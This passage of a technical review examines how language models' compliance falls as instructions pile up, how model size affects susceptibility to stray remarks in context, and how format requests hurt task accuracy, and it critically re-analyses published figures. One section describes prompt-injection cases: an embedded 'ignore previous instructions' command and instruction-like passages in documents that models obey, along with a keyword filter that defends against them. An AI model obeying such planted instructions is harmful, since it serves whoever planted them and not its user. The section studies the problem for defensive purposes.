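The cleanest support for multiplication comes from *When Instructions Multiply*. Its 15 types of writing instruction are ones that models can mostly follow alone, and each of its 216 writing tasks appears with every load from one to ten. The researchers also ran a coding test with up to six rules of style. For both, they report the per-instruction rate under the full load, so anyone can multiply it out and compare the result with the measured all-satisfied rate:

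| Model and test | Per-instruction rate | Multiplied out | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort), 10 writing instructions | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10 writing instructions | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, 10 writing instructions | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 10 writing instructions | 74% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, 6 coding rules | 94% | 69% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6 coding rules | 80% | 26% | 1% |

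The figures in the first five rows agree well, and they show that a modest gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of fully compliant answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of following the writing instructions was eight percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, and it produced more than twice as many fully compliant answers.

The last row goes wrong because the coding prompt with six rules always contains the same six. One of them limits each line of code to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when the other five were present. Nearly every answer failed because of this one rule, even though the average rate was 80%. With a fixed set of instructions, an average rate can make a prompt look far easier than it is. Multiplying the six separate rates avoids this problem.

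The researchers tested several ways to predict the all-satisfied rate on tasks and combinations of instructions they had held back. With ten writing instructions, multiplying the rates for instructions given alone missed the true figure by an average of 34 percentage points. Multiplying each instruction's rate when all ten were given together missed by only two, which is good evidence that failures were close to independent in this test. This second method is less useful for forecasting, because someone has to run the model with all ten instructions to get the rates.

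A simple regression did equally well at ten instructions. It fits a smooth curve that predicts the share of fully compliant answers from the number of instructions alone, and about 500 answers were enough to fit it. Its average error was two points at ten instructions and four points at five instructions. This accuracy probably depends on drawing the prompts' instructions from the same pool of types, so it can't be assumed for a prompt with mostly length limits.

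The regression was also less accurate when predicting results for more instructions than its data covered. With results for up to nine instructions, it predicted the rate for ten to within three points on average, but it missed by 15 points when it had results for only up to five. Trials on short prompts are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle much longer ones.

The measured success rate also depends on how the answers are checked. GPT-4o met all ten instructions in 21% of its answers when a fixed program checked them. The figure rose to 66% when GPT-4o judged the answers itself, which would have hidden most of the drop.

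### Up to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, took the count much higher. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were the same every time: a range for the word count, a set number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and no exclamation marks. All the others required or banned particular words. At each load, a program checked 160 answers per model, and these are the shares that met every rule:

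| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Eliav's summary gives the rate as zero for every model by 80 rules, which is very nearly right. The percentages correspond to four perfect answers out of 800 at 80 rules, three from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B, and none at 120 or 160 rules.

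Changing the prompt's layout made little difference. Eliav presented the same rules as a formatted list, plain lines, prose or a table, and no layout was reliably best. The largest gap between the formatted list and plain lines was about five points in the per-instruction rate. Gemini was an exception with prose and tables. At 80 rules, its rate was 11 points lower with prose and 15 points lower with a table than with plain lines. Many of those answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. One malfunction of this kind makes an answer fail dozens of rules at once, as the missing tags did in Vasileva's test.

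Eliav also tested the rules in both the user's message and the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. At 160 rules, placing them in the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-instruction rate by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini's by 8.7, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer could reasonably test both positions, but the all-satisfied rate stayed low in each. Eliav suggests redesigning a prompt once it reaches roughly 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules across several turns.

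The share of perfect answers fell much faster than it would have if the success rate per rule had stayed constant. Claude Sonnet 5's result at ten rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its answers would have been perfect at 40 rules and 60% at 80. Instead, the results imply a rate of about 98.6% per rule at 20 rules and 96.5% at 40. The rate fell even though the added rules were easier, since they concerned single words and Eliav counts the five fixed rules as the harder ones. Something about having many rules at once made the model less likely to follow each one. One possible cause is the word limit, because every required word takes up part of the same short essay.

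## The view that larger models are more easily led by what else is in the prompt

More of the prompt usually affects a larger model's output, including material that should not. A small model may not act on a stray request in a document because it fails to identify it as a request. If a larger model identifies the request and acts on it, the extra parameters have made the answer worse.

### A contest for tasks that get worse with size

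Researchers began to collect such cases in 2022 through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Entrants submitted sets of questions on which larger models did worse, and the organisers checked them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants could not use. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among the 99 submissions. All 11 won third prizes, and the organisers awarded no larger prizes, partly because many entries didn't show that the failure would matter in real use. In the contest, "larger" meant trained with more computation, which can come from more parameters or more training text.

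McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models can do worse on some tasks. The models may repeat memorised text instead of following instructions, for example by ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when the prompt requires "heavy". They may imitate common human errors, or follow an accidental pattern in the prompt's examples. They may also do a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one or is a step towards it.

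In one winning entry, models must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" or "pigeon". The easier task is to link beagles with dogs, and the real task is to take account of the "not". A small model can do neither, so it guesses and gets about half of such questions right. A medium-sized model makes the link but misses the "not", so it answers "dog" and scores below half. A still larger model could do both, and its score would recover.

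Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found some recoveries of this kind. They ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the original contest. Performance recovered at the largest size on six tasks, improved steadily on one and kept getting worse on four. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the recovery was only partial on three of the six, including the one with the beagle, where the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Wei and colleagues offered the distractor-task account as a hypothesis and did not test it.

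The entry closest to the problem of added context showed the opposite trend, with models improving before they got worse. The model must repeat or capitalise some sentences without obeying anything written in them. The last sentence is itself a command, such as one to ignore previous instructions and list the seven dwarves. Models improved up to a certain amount of training, apparently because they learned to copy the pattern. With more training they got worse, apparently because they began to follow the command.

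This was one of the four tasks on which PaLM's performance kept getting worse with size. McKenzie and colleagues thought the problem would probably persist because training had not taught models to distinguish instructions from other text. But their score was based on the probability a model assigned to the right continuation, so it doesn't measure how often the models would have obeyed the command in a written answer.

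### Stray remarks in a document

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested more recent models on a milder version of this problem. Each prompt in their test, DistractionIF, has one main task, such as translating or classifying, and a reference text to apply it to. The text contains three remarks that look like instructions but are not meant for the model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the prompts, using a list of more than 40 kinds of remark.

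In one example, the user pastes in a forwarded report about a server failure and asks for the names, places, times and events in it. A thread of comments from colleagues follows the report. One wants lines of no more than 15 characters for a mobile screen, another wants any Python code to follow a style guide, and a manager wants the key points of a weekly summary as a numbered list. The model should extract the details the user asked for and ignore the requests in the comments.

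GPT-4o judges each answer against five yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all five. The answer must complete the main task, disregard each of the three remarks and keep the right format. The researchers checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgments for each of several models and found few errors, mostly in borderline cases.

The main result concerns Alibaba's open Qwen3 models when they answer without writing out reasoning first. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, passed 65.97% of the time, and the largest, with 235 billion, passed 37.6%. These are averages over three layouts: the text and the task in one message, the text in an earlier message, and the task in the system prompt. Scores fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three.

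If the five criteria were equally hard and independent, the two pass rates would imply that the smaller model met each criterion 92% of the time and the larger model 82%. This gap is smaller than the gap in pass rates, but it is still large given that the larger model has almost 400 times as many parameters.

The remarks may not cause all of the failures. In the server example, the user doesn't specify an output format, so a model that numbers its lists by default would fail the criterion about the manager's request. Scores on the same tasks without the remarks would show how often this happens, but Su and colleagues don't report any. If larger models tend to format their answers more heavily, the test would exaggerate how much more easily they are distracted.

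The researchers looked for a cause in the probabilities that the models assign to good and bad answers. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A lower perplexity means that the text is more likely under the model. For example, a model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. For 131 prompts, they compared the perplexity of a correct answer with that of an answer that had failed all five criteria.

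| Qwen3 model | Perplexity of correct answers | Perplexity of distracted answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models favour correct answers over distracted ones by a smaller margin. The likelihood ratio of correct to distracted answers does fall from 1.7B upwards, but the comparison favours that result because Qwen3-235B wrote all the distracted answers and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct ones. The larger Qwen3 models probably resemble Qwen3-235B more closely than the smaller ones do, so they would assign its writing a higher probability whatever it contained. A fairer test would use correct and distracted answers written by the same model. Even in this test, the correct answers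 were more likely on average at every model size.

The researchers then trained the 8B model on 2,000 new examples with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward. Each answer's reward was the share of the five criteria it met.

| Layout | 8B model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text and task in one message | 54.0% | 66.0% |
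| Text in an earlier message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Task in the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The average rose from 59% to 69%, above the smallest model's 66%, and scores on IFEval and IFBench went up slightly. An 8B model can therefore do better than a 0.6B one, and the weakness seems to depend at least partly on training. But the new examples came from the same process as the test, so the training may not help as much with other kinds of stray remark. The perplexity ratio moved only from 1.45 to 1.51 while the pass rate in the single-message layout rose by 12 points, so other things must also affect the pass rate.

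Letting the models reason before answering lowered the scores of Qwen3's dense models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It raised the scores of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Su and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from reasoning here. But one of the three has 30 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the largest dense model, so total size can't be the whole explanation.

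The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of design in the reasoning results. The main result has the same problem, since the 0.6B model is dense and the 235B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 22 billion parameters per token.

DistractionIF also gives a reason to doubt that large models in general have this problem. Leading commercial models, among them versions of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly did better overall than the open ones, though none resisted the remarks completely. Their developers don't publish sizes, but few people would guess that these models are small. (Gemini 3 Pro may have had an advantage, because it had written the test.)

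In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend outside DistractionIF. They studied models that write questions and answers about documents, which developers then use to train other models. When a document contained a passage that looked like an instruction, such as a template for refusing requests, the model answering the questions tended to obey it. Where the passage conflicted with the task, larger models obeyed more often. A simple keyword and pattern filter, which removed suspicious passages before the model read them, cut the average rate of obedience from 88% to 13% and left nearly all the clean text in place.

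### False claims and random words

Text in a prompt can mislead a model even when it doesn't look like an instruction. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models become more likely to produce a word simply because it appeared earlier in the prompt, even if the word was chosen at random, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how this effect changes with model size in *Better and Worse with Scale*.

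Before a model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives each one a raw score, or logit. For a token *t*, contextual entrainment is the change in that score when some text precedes the question:

Δ*t* = logit(*t* | with the text) − logit(*t* | without it)

For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the right answer is "Berlin". Putting the sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" first raises the score for "Munich", and Δ is the size of that increase. If Δ*t* is 1 and the other scores stay the same, the odds of *t* against any other token rise by a factor of about 2.7.

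Kukreja and colleagues tested seven open Cerebras-GPT models from 2023 on questions about 47 kinds of fact. The table shows an example of each kind of preceding text and the average change in score for the misleading word.

| Text before the question | Misleading word | 111M parameters | 13B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
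| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | mammals | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random: "Telescope." | Telescope | 0.82 | 1.97 |

As the models grew, the influence of a false statement in the prompt fell to about a quarter of its original level, while the influence of a random word more than doubled. According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in size roughly halves the influence of a false statement and raises that of a random word by about 65%. Pythia, another family of open models, showed the same trends between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

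Kukreja and colleagues think that larger models are better both at repeating patterns from the prompt and at filtering out text that conflicts with what they have learned. A false claim about Germany can be filtered out because it conflicts with what a model has learned, but the word "telescope" doesn't conflict with anything. The researchers didn't look inside the models to check this explanation.

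About a third of the fall for false statements occurred because the larger models gave the wrong answer a higher score even without any preceding text (6.19 at 13B, against 3.65 at 111M), so the false statement had less to add. The rest occurred because the wrong answer's score with the false statement present fell from 13.35 to 8.49. The right answer, which had scored far below the wrong one in the smallest model, scored slightly above it in the largest.

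Putting a random word in front of the question reduced the right answer's lead over that word by more in the largest model than in the smallest. But the largest model started with a bigger lead, so it was still much less likely to answer with a random word such as "telescope". With the random word present, the lead was 5.54 in the smallest model and 8.24 in the largest, or odds of about 250 to 1 and about 3,800 to 1.

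These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the results could differ for the assistants people use. Niu and colleagues found contextual entrainment in an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but we can't tell from one model whether the trends with size persist after such training.

Larger models were better at resisting false statements but more likely to follow stray remarks. Both findings can hold because a model's knowledge can give it a reason to reject a false statement, but not a request for a numbered list, which is neither true nor false. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) describes a similar split. Larger models were better at resisting misleading hints about the answer to a question but, except in the Gemma family, also tended to comply more when the prompt explicitly directed them to choose a wrong answer.

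In the bus example, a larger model might therefore be better at leaving out the related fact about the strike in the next town, but worse at ignoring an editor's note in the report, "cut this to one paragraph". *Lost in the Noise* (2026) is consistent with this interpretation, since larger models in the same Qwen3 family were generally better at resisting other kinds of distractor.

Larger models may still have trouble putting instructions in the system prompt ahead of those in the user's message. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested prompts in which the two conflicted. GPT-4o gave the system prompt priority 40.8% of the time, less often than the smaller GPT-4o mini, at 45.8%. Llama's 70B model did so 16.4% of the time, more often than its 8B version, at 10.1%. Both larger models were better than their smaller counterparts at following a single instruction.

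### When helpful detail disappears

Larger models could also depend more on helpful added detail. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, tested this with models that plan a robot's actions in a simulated home. They wrote 1,303 pairs of instructions, each with a detailed version and a shorter one that should lead to the same result. For example, "Cook the tomato in the microwave, put it on the counter by the sink" becomes "Cook the tomato and place it by the sink". Three people had to agree that the meaning was unchanged and that the shorter version was still clear.

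The researchers compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images as well as text:

| Model | Success with detail | Success without | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1.9% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 32B | 26.2% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 72B | 43.5% | 28.4% | 34.7% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the loss of detail. The 3B model's results provide almost no support for this. It succeeded at only about 25 of 1,303 tasks, so its score had little room to fall, and the difference between the two versions was about one task.

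The comparison between the 32B and 72B models is more informative, because both scored high enough with detailed instructions for their scores to drop. But the 72B model did better with the short instructions than the 32B model did with the detailed ones. The extra tasks it completed may also have been harder ones, where the detail mattered more. Testing whether size itself creates the dependence on detail would require comparing the two models on tasks that both can do with full instructions.

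The 72B model also recovered much of what it had lost when the researchers told it to focus on the target object and its final state, and to assume nothing that the instruction didn't specify. The relative drop shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%, though the model's score with detailed instructions fell from 43.5% to 40.0%. The larger model was evidently better at planning from short instructions than its first score suggested.

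### How often size hurts

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared smaller and larger open models on tasks that involve images, and the larger model still did better in 74.8% of comparisons. When both models reasoned step by step on 375 cases in which the smaller one had done better, the smaller model's typical lead disappeared. It kept a substantial lead in 96 cases, and the larger model moved ahead in 101.

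Some cases of inverse scaling may come from the way larger models answer rather than from anything that misleads them. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 questions from standard tests. On 115 of these, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim attributes this to mistakes that the larger models introduce by answering at length. When Hakim asked seven of the models for brief answers to the 115 questions, the gap narrowed from 44 percentage points to 15, almost entirely because the larger models improved.

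Part of that improvement may come from how Hakim chose the questions. The larger models had done badly on all of them, and because they always picked the most probable token, they would have repeated the same mistakes on the same prompt. Any change to the prompt gave them a new chance to get the answer right. Brevity also made no real difference on the reading comprehension set, where the gap stayed at about 24 points. Long answers therefore seem a poor explanation for failures when a model has to work from a passage of text.

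## Whether instructions interfere with one another and with the task

The council officer wants at most 30 words and exactly three bullet points. A model might meet either requirement alone but fail to meet both together, because every bullet uses up words. The requirements might also make its answer less accurate, so that it gives the wrong cause for the fall in passengers. Multiplying the success rates for each requirement alone would account for neither problem.

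### A test for one pair

Let P(A) be the share of answers that meet instruction A when the prompt contains no other instruction, and P(B) the same for B. P(A and B) is the share that meet both when the prompt contains both. The interference between them is

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)

If a model follows instruction A 90% of the time and instruction B 80% of the time, it should follow both in 72% of answers if the instructions don't affect each other. If it follows both in only 50%, the difference is −0.22. A negative difference means the instructions conflict, and a positive one means they help each other.

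Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, calculated this for 231 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the instructions to keep to 50 words and to put a "Reasoning" heading before its answer when each was given alone. When given both, it followed both in 40% of answers, which gives −0.60.

The figure combines two effects. Let Q(A) and Q(B) be the separate success rates when both instructions are present. The interference is then the sum of

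- Q(A)Q(B) − P(A)P(B), the change in how often the model follows each one
- P(A and B) − Q(A)Q(B), which depends on whether the failures tend to occur in the same answers.

Suppose Sonnet always wrote the heading but kept to the word limit only 40% of the time. The first part would then be −0.60 and the second part zero. A test that only measures whether failures occur together, like Vasileva's correlation test, would not detect this conflict.

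### Up to 20 instructions drawn at random

Anand and Chattaraj used 22 instructions that a program can check. They include "output valid JSON" (a data format that other software can read), a maximum of 50 words, a minimum of 150 words, exactly five bullets, and lower case throughout. The researchers drew random sets of one to 20 instructions and attached them to requests for advice. These are the per-instruction rates:

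| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

Part of this fall was unavoidable because the researchers did not screen out impossible combinations, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts either. By their count, 15 of the 231 instruction pairs are logically impossible. Nine of these involve JSON, mostly because it has no place for headings or bullet lists. A random set of five instructions contains 0.65 impossible pairs on average, and a set of 20 contains about 12.

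A perfect model would follow the most instructions by ignoring the JSON instruction, the lower-case rule, an instruction to wrap the answer in a code block, and one of the two length limits. It could then follow about 82% of the instructions, averaged over all possible sets of 20. So even a perfect model would have missed at least 18 of the 40 percentage points that Sonnet missed. The true maximum is probably below 82%, because instructions that are compatible in pairs may not all be compatible in one answer. For example, a fifty-word answer has little room for separate sections on reasoning, assumptions, alternatives, and pros and cons.

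A model's score also depends on which instructions it drops. A model that always outputs JSON when given a set of 20 instructions can follow only about 55% of them. GPT-5-mini scored much lower, so JSON can't fully explain its score. It also wasn't the weakest model on every task. When the researchers attached the instructions to coding problems, it followed 44% of a set of 20, about the same as Sonnet.

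Anand and Chattaraj illustrate the problem with an answer in which GPT-5-mini wrote JSON and failed four of the other seven instructions. They describe all four as impossible once the model had chosen JSON. That is right for the closing summary line and the "Assumptions" heading, but the model could have met the other two instructions. JSON can be entirely lower case, and a line break near the start would have kept the first line within its limit of ten words. The researchers' own list of impossible pairs doesn't include JSON with either of these instructions.

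### Which instructions clash

Of the 216 pairs that an answer can satisfy, Sonnet met 26 significantly less often than the separate rates predict. Five of the strongest conflicts:

| Instructions | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullets; an "Assumptions" section with at least two items | 100% | 0% |
| A "Summary:" line at the end; a line stating confidence as a number | 95% | 0% |
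| Valid JSON; exactly three numbered citations | 90% | 10% |
| At most 50 words; a "Reasoning" heading before the answer | 100% | 40% |
| At least three bullets; exactly three numbered citations | 90% | 45% |

The first conflict probably comes from how the program counted list items. If Sonnet wrote five bullets of advice and then listed two assumptions, the program would have counted seven. An answer with three bullets of advice and two assumptions would have passed. In the second conflict, Sonnet may have put the confidence figure last, where the summary had to go. In each pair, both instructions affect the same feature of the answer, and Sonnet seems to have handled each as if the other were absent.

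The 26 pairs are 12.0% of the 216, which matches the rate of about 12% that Anand and Chattaraj report. But their 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes this estimate. A standard calculation for 26 out of 216 gives roughly 8% to 17%. The researchers acknowledge that the count depends on which rule decides significance, so perhaps they calculated the interval under a different rule. The counts for Gemini and GPT-5-mini, 34 and 23, are about 16% and 11%. Before the experiment, they had predicted that at least 15% of pairs would conflict. Sonnet reaches that level only if the impossible pairs count too.

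The other pairs may also interfere. The rates published for the strongest conflicts are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 answers per pair, too few to reliably detect a ten-point loss. The researchers also found that about as many pairs help each other as conflict, as when a required section gives the model a natural place to name its sources. But these gains must be small on average, because success rates on single instructions were already around 96%.

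Anand and Chattaraj consider the pattern of conflicts to be shared across models because the models' rankings of all 231 pairs correlate at 0.23 to 0.28. Most of that correlation comes from the 15 impossible pairs. If those pairs ranked lowest for two models and the models' rankings of the other pairs were unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.18. A developer therefore can't assume that a conflict found in one model will appear in another, except for the obvious clashes with JSON.

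Conflicts between pairs of instructions also don't explain why some models decline more than others. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three models but the steepest decline. The researchers attribute its decline to the accumulation of instructions, although in their summary they attribute the overall decline to conflicts.

### Why other tests find so little interference

Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, but only after removing combinations of instructions that no answer could satisfy. The test also ignored any drop in the rate at which each instruction was followed. The strongest correlations in that study also involved instructions about the same feature, such as the number of sentences. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Most pairs of instructions are largely unrelated, but a few that concern the same part of the answer conflict severely.

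*ComplexIF* supports this for small numbers of instructions. The average per-instruction rate stayed between 33% and 40% as the number of instructions in a conversation rose from one to three. Adding instructions therefore did not make each one harder to follow, at least among tasks that a strong model could solve.

Rates can also fall when instructions don't conflict. The word-replacement rules in Kutomanov's test can't conflict, yet GPT-4o mini became less accurate with each added rule. Long lists of instructions seem to reduce accuracy in general, and conflicts between particular pairs can reduce it further.

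The bus prompt contains one known conflict. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested four pairs of rules that looked likely to compete. When one rule set a word count and the other a number of bullets, all three models met both rules 15 to 22 percentage points less often than they met an average pair. Results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that these two rules interfere with each other, rather than just being harder than most. In other prompts with several rules, the model met each of the two about 96% of the time, so it should meet both about 93% of the time if they don't interfere, but it did so only about 80% of the time.

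It is hard to guess in advance which rules will clash. Mittal expected models to have trouble when asked for both a postscript and quotation marks around the whole answer, since both affect how the answer ends. All three models did better on that pair than on the average pair, by margins ranging from small to large.

### Failing tasks the model could already do

None of these tests would detect a wrong answer to the officer's question. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured how much added instructions harm a model's performance on the task itself. They gave a model maths problems, coding problems and questions that require combining several facts, and kept only those it solved. From each correct answer they extracted five requirements that the answer already met, covering its length, keywords, style, method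 and structure. They added these requirements to the problem and ran the model again. The model's SustainScore is the share of these problems it still solved.

The requirements can't make a problem unsolvable, because the model has already written a correct answer that meets them all. In a check of 200 requirements, 97.5% matched the original answer. Yet with the requirements added, every model failed some problems it had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, keeping an average of 91.4% of its successes across the three kinds of task. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94.3% in maths but only 50.8% in coding.

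These scores exaggerate the harm the requirements do. A model only barely solves some problems, and any change to the prompt might make it fail them. New successes can't offset these failures, because the test leaves out every problem the model failed the first time. So a model could score below 100% even if the requirements did no harm.

Qi and colleagues ran a control that helps separate the two effects, though only on maths problems and with six models. They reworded each problem, without changing its meaning, until it was as long as the version with requirements.

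| Model | Reworded problem | Requirements added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 6.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.2 |

Rewording causes about half of the total loss on average, though the researchers call its effect negligible. The requirements themselves account for three to eight points, which is still a real loss because the model had shown that it could do everything the prompt asked.

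Qi and colleagues also varied the number of requirements in maths, asking eight models to include or avoid between one and 16 keywords. The share of problems still solved fell sharply over the first five requirements and then levelled off. It averaged 84%, although the models met over 94% of the requirements. The number mattered less when the requirements were of different types. The 15 smaller models in the main experiment kept an average of 87% of their successes with all five requirements, and between 87.5% and 90.4% with one, depending on its type. In coding, they kept 64% with five and between 70% and 87% with one. Added requirements seem to reduce success more in coding, but without a reworded control it is unclear how much of the loss they cause.

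Some of the coding failures involve only a small part of the code. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function with a particular name, and an added requirement was to use the word "close" in a function or variable name. The model put "close" into the name of the required function. The code was otherwise correct, but it failed a test that called the function by its original name. Other failures are plain mistakes. In one maths problem, where the added requirements included writing at least 18 full sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

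### What attention can show about the cause

Qi and colleagues also looked at the models' attention weights. At each step, they found the smallest group of tokens that together received half of the attention. They then divided the requirement tokens' share of this group by those tokens' share of the whole text. If requirements make up 5% of the text but 20% of the group, the score is 4. The researchers averaged these scores over the model's last four layers.

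On maths problems, failed answers had higher scores for attention to the requirements than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much of this attention interferes with the reasoning.

The correlation also fits other explanations. Harder requirements may both attract more attention and cause more failures. Or the reasoning may go wrong first, leaving the model with little to do at the end except satisfy the format. A better test would reduce the model's attention to the requirements while it answers and check whether it solves more problems. The result also suggests that dropped instructions and failed tasks may have different causes. A model might miss an instruction because its attention is spread too thinly, but here the tasks failed when the model paid more attention to the instructions.

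### The cost of asking for a format

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gave models every question in three tests of maths, science and logic, which avoided the problem of selecting only solved questions. The models answered with and without a request to use JSON or one of three other formats, and an answer in the wrong format could still count as correct. The format request alone lowered the average accuracy of six open models by one to seven points.

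Their data also show that counting only lost successes can overstate how much an instruction hurts accuracy. When the prompt asked for a format, the open models got wrong 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free form. Yet their overall accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, because they also correctly answered many questions they had previously missed.

Lee and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than attention, which is that the request for formatting may have cut short the working that the model needed to write out. Formatted answers were typically about 160 tokens shorter, and a correct answer was most likely to become wrong when its length changed the most. When a model solved the problem first and formatted the answer in a second step, most of the loss in accuracy disappeared.

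Format requests don't always hurt performance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did no worse on average when asked for a specific format, and two of them did clearly better on logic puzzles, perhaps because the format included a field for reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise argues that JSON doesn't hurt the performance of strong models with capacity to spare. It cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

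Studies also disagree about whether the loss comes from asking for JSON or from enforcing it, which software can do by blocking any token that would break the format. Lee and colleagues found that enforcement added little to the loss caused by the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse on 200 school arithmetic problems. Asking for JSON did little harm or even helped, but enforcing it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25 points and Qwen3 8B's by only one, so the effect of enforcement seems to depend heavily on the model. The request may have done so little harm because these problems were easier and needed less written working.

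### Format rules combined with a second task

Mittal also tested whether a demanding task makes a model neglect a format rule. The experiment took 90 prompts from IFEval, each with a small writing task and one rule, and added a second task, such as a trivia question, some arithmetic or an article to summarise. Without the second task, the three models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of answers. Adding a second task lowered this rate by 1 to 20 percentage points, and the largest falls came when that task was five arithmetic problems.

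Mittal compares this to people forgetting something they had planned to do later. Compliance fell most for rules about how the answer should end, and hardly at all for bans on commas or particular words. But many of the prompts leave it unclear whether the rule covers the whole answer or only part of it. In one, the model must write a rap song that finishes with "Peace!" and no further words, and then summarize a news article. OpenAI's o4-mini ended the song correctly and wrote the summary after it, which the program counted as a failure. Mittal examined 187 answers that completed the second task but broke the rule. In about 90% of them, by Mittal's categories, the model had followed the rule in one part of the answer but not in the rest. Some of these models may have taken the rule to apply only to the first task, as many people would.

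Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when Mittal labelled the rule as important and repeated a reminder at the end. But this version also dropped the original writing task, which made it clearer what the rule applied to, so the improvement can't be credited to the reminder alone.

The most striking figure in the study is a fall in o4-mini's accuracy on arithmetic from 93% to 27% when the prompt included a format rule. The full results show that the number of problems changed as well:

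| Prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no rule | 93.3% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| One problem with a rule | 85.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Three problems with a rule | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
| Five problems with a rule | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

Mittal did not test prompts with three problems and no rule, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 27% comes from the rule. Oddly, o4-mini also did twice as well on five problems as on three. The scoring program took the last number in the answer as the result, which may have distorted the scores for prompts with several problems. With a single problem, the format rule lowered o4-mini's score by seven points, DeepSeek's by three and Llama's by 11. Some of that drop could also come from the scoring, because a required postscript can put another number after the right one.

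## Whether added context harms by its length or by its content

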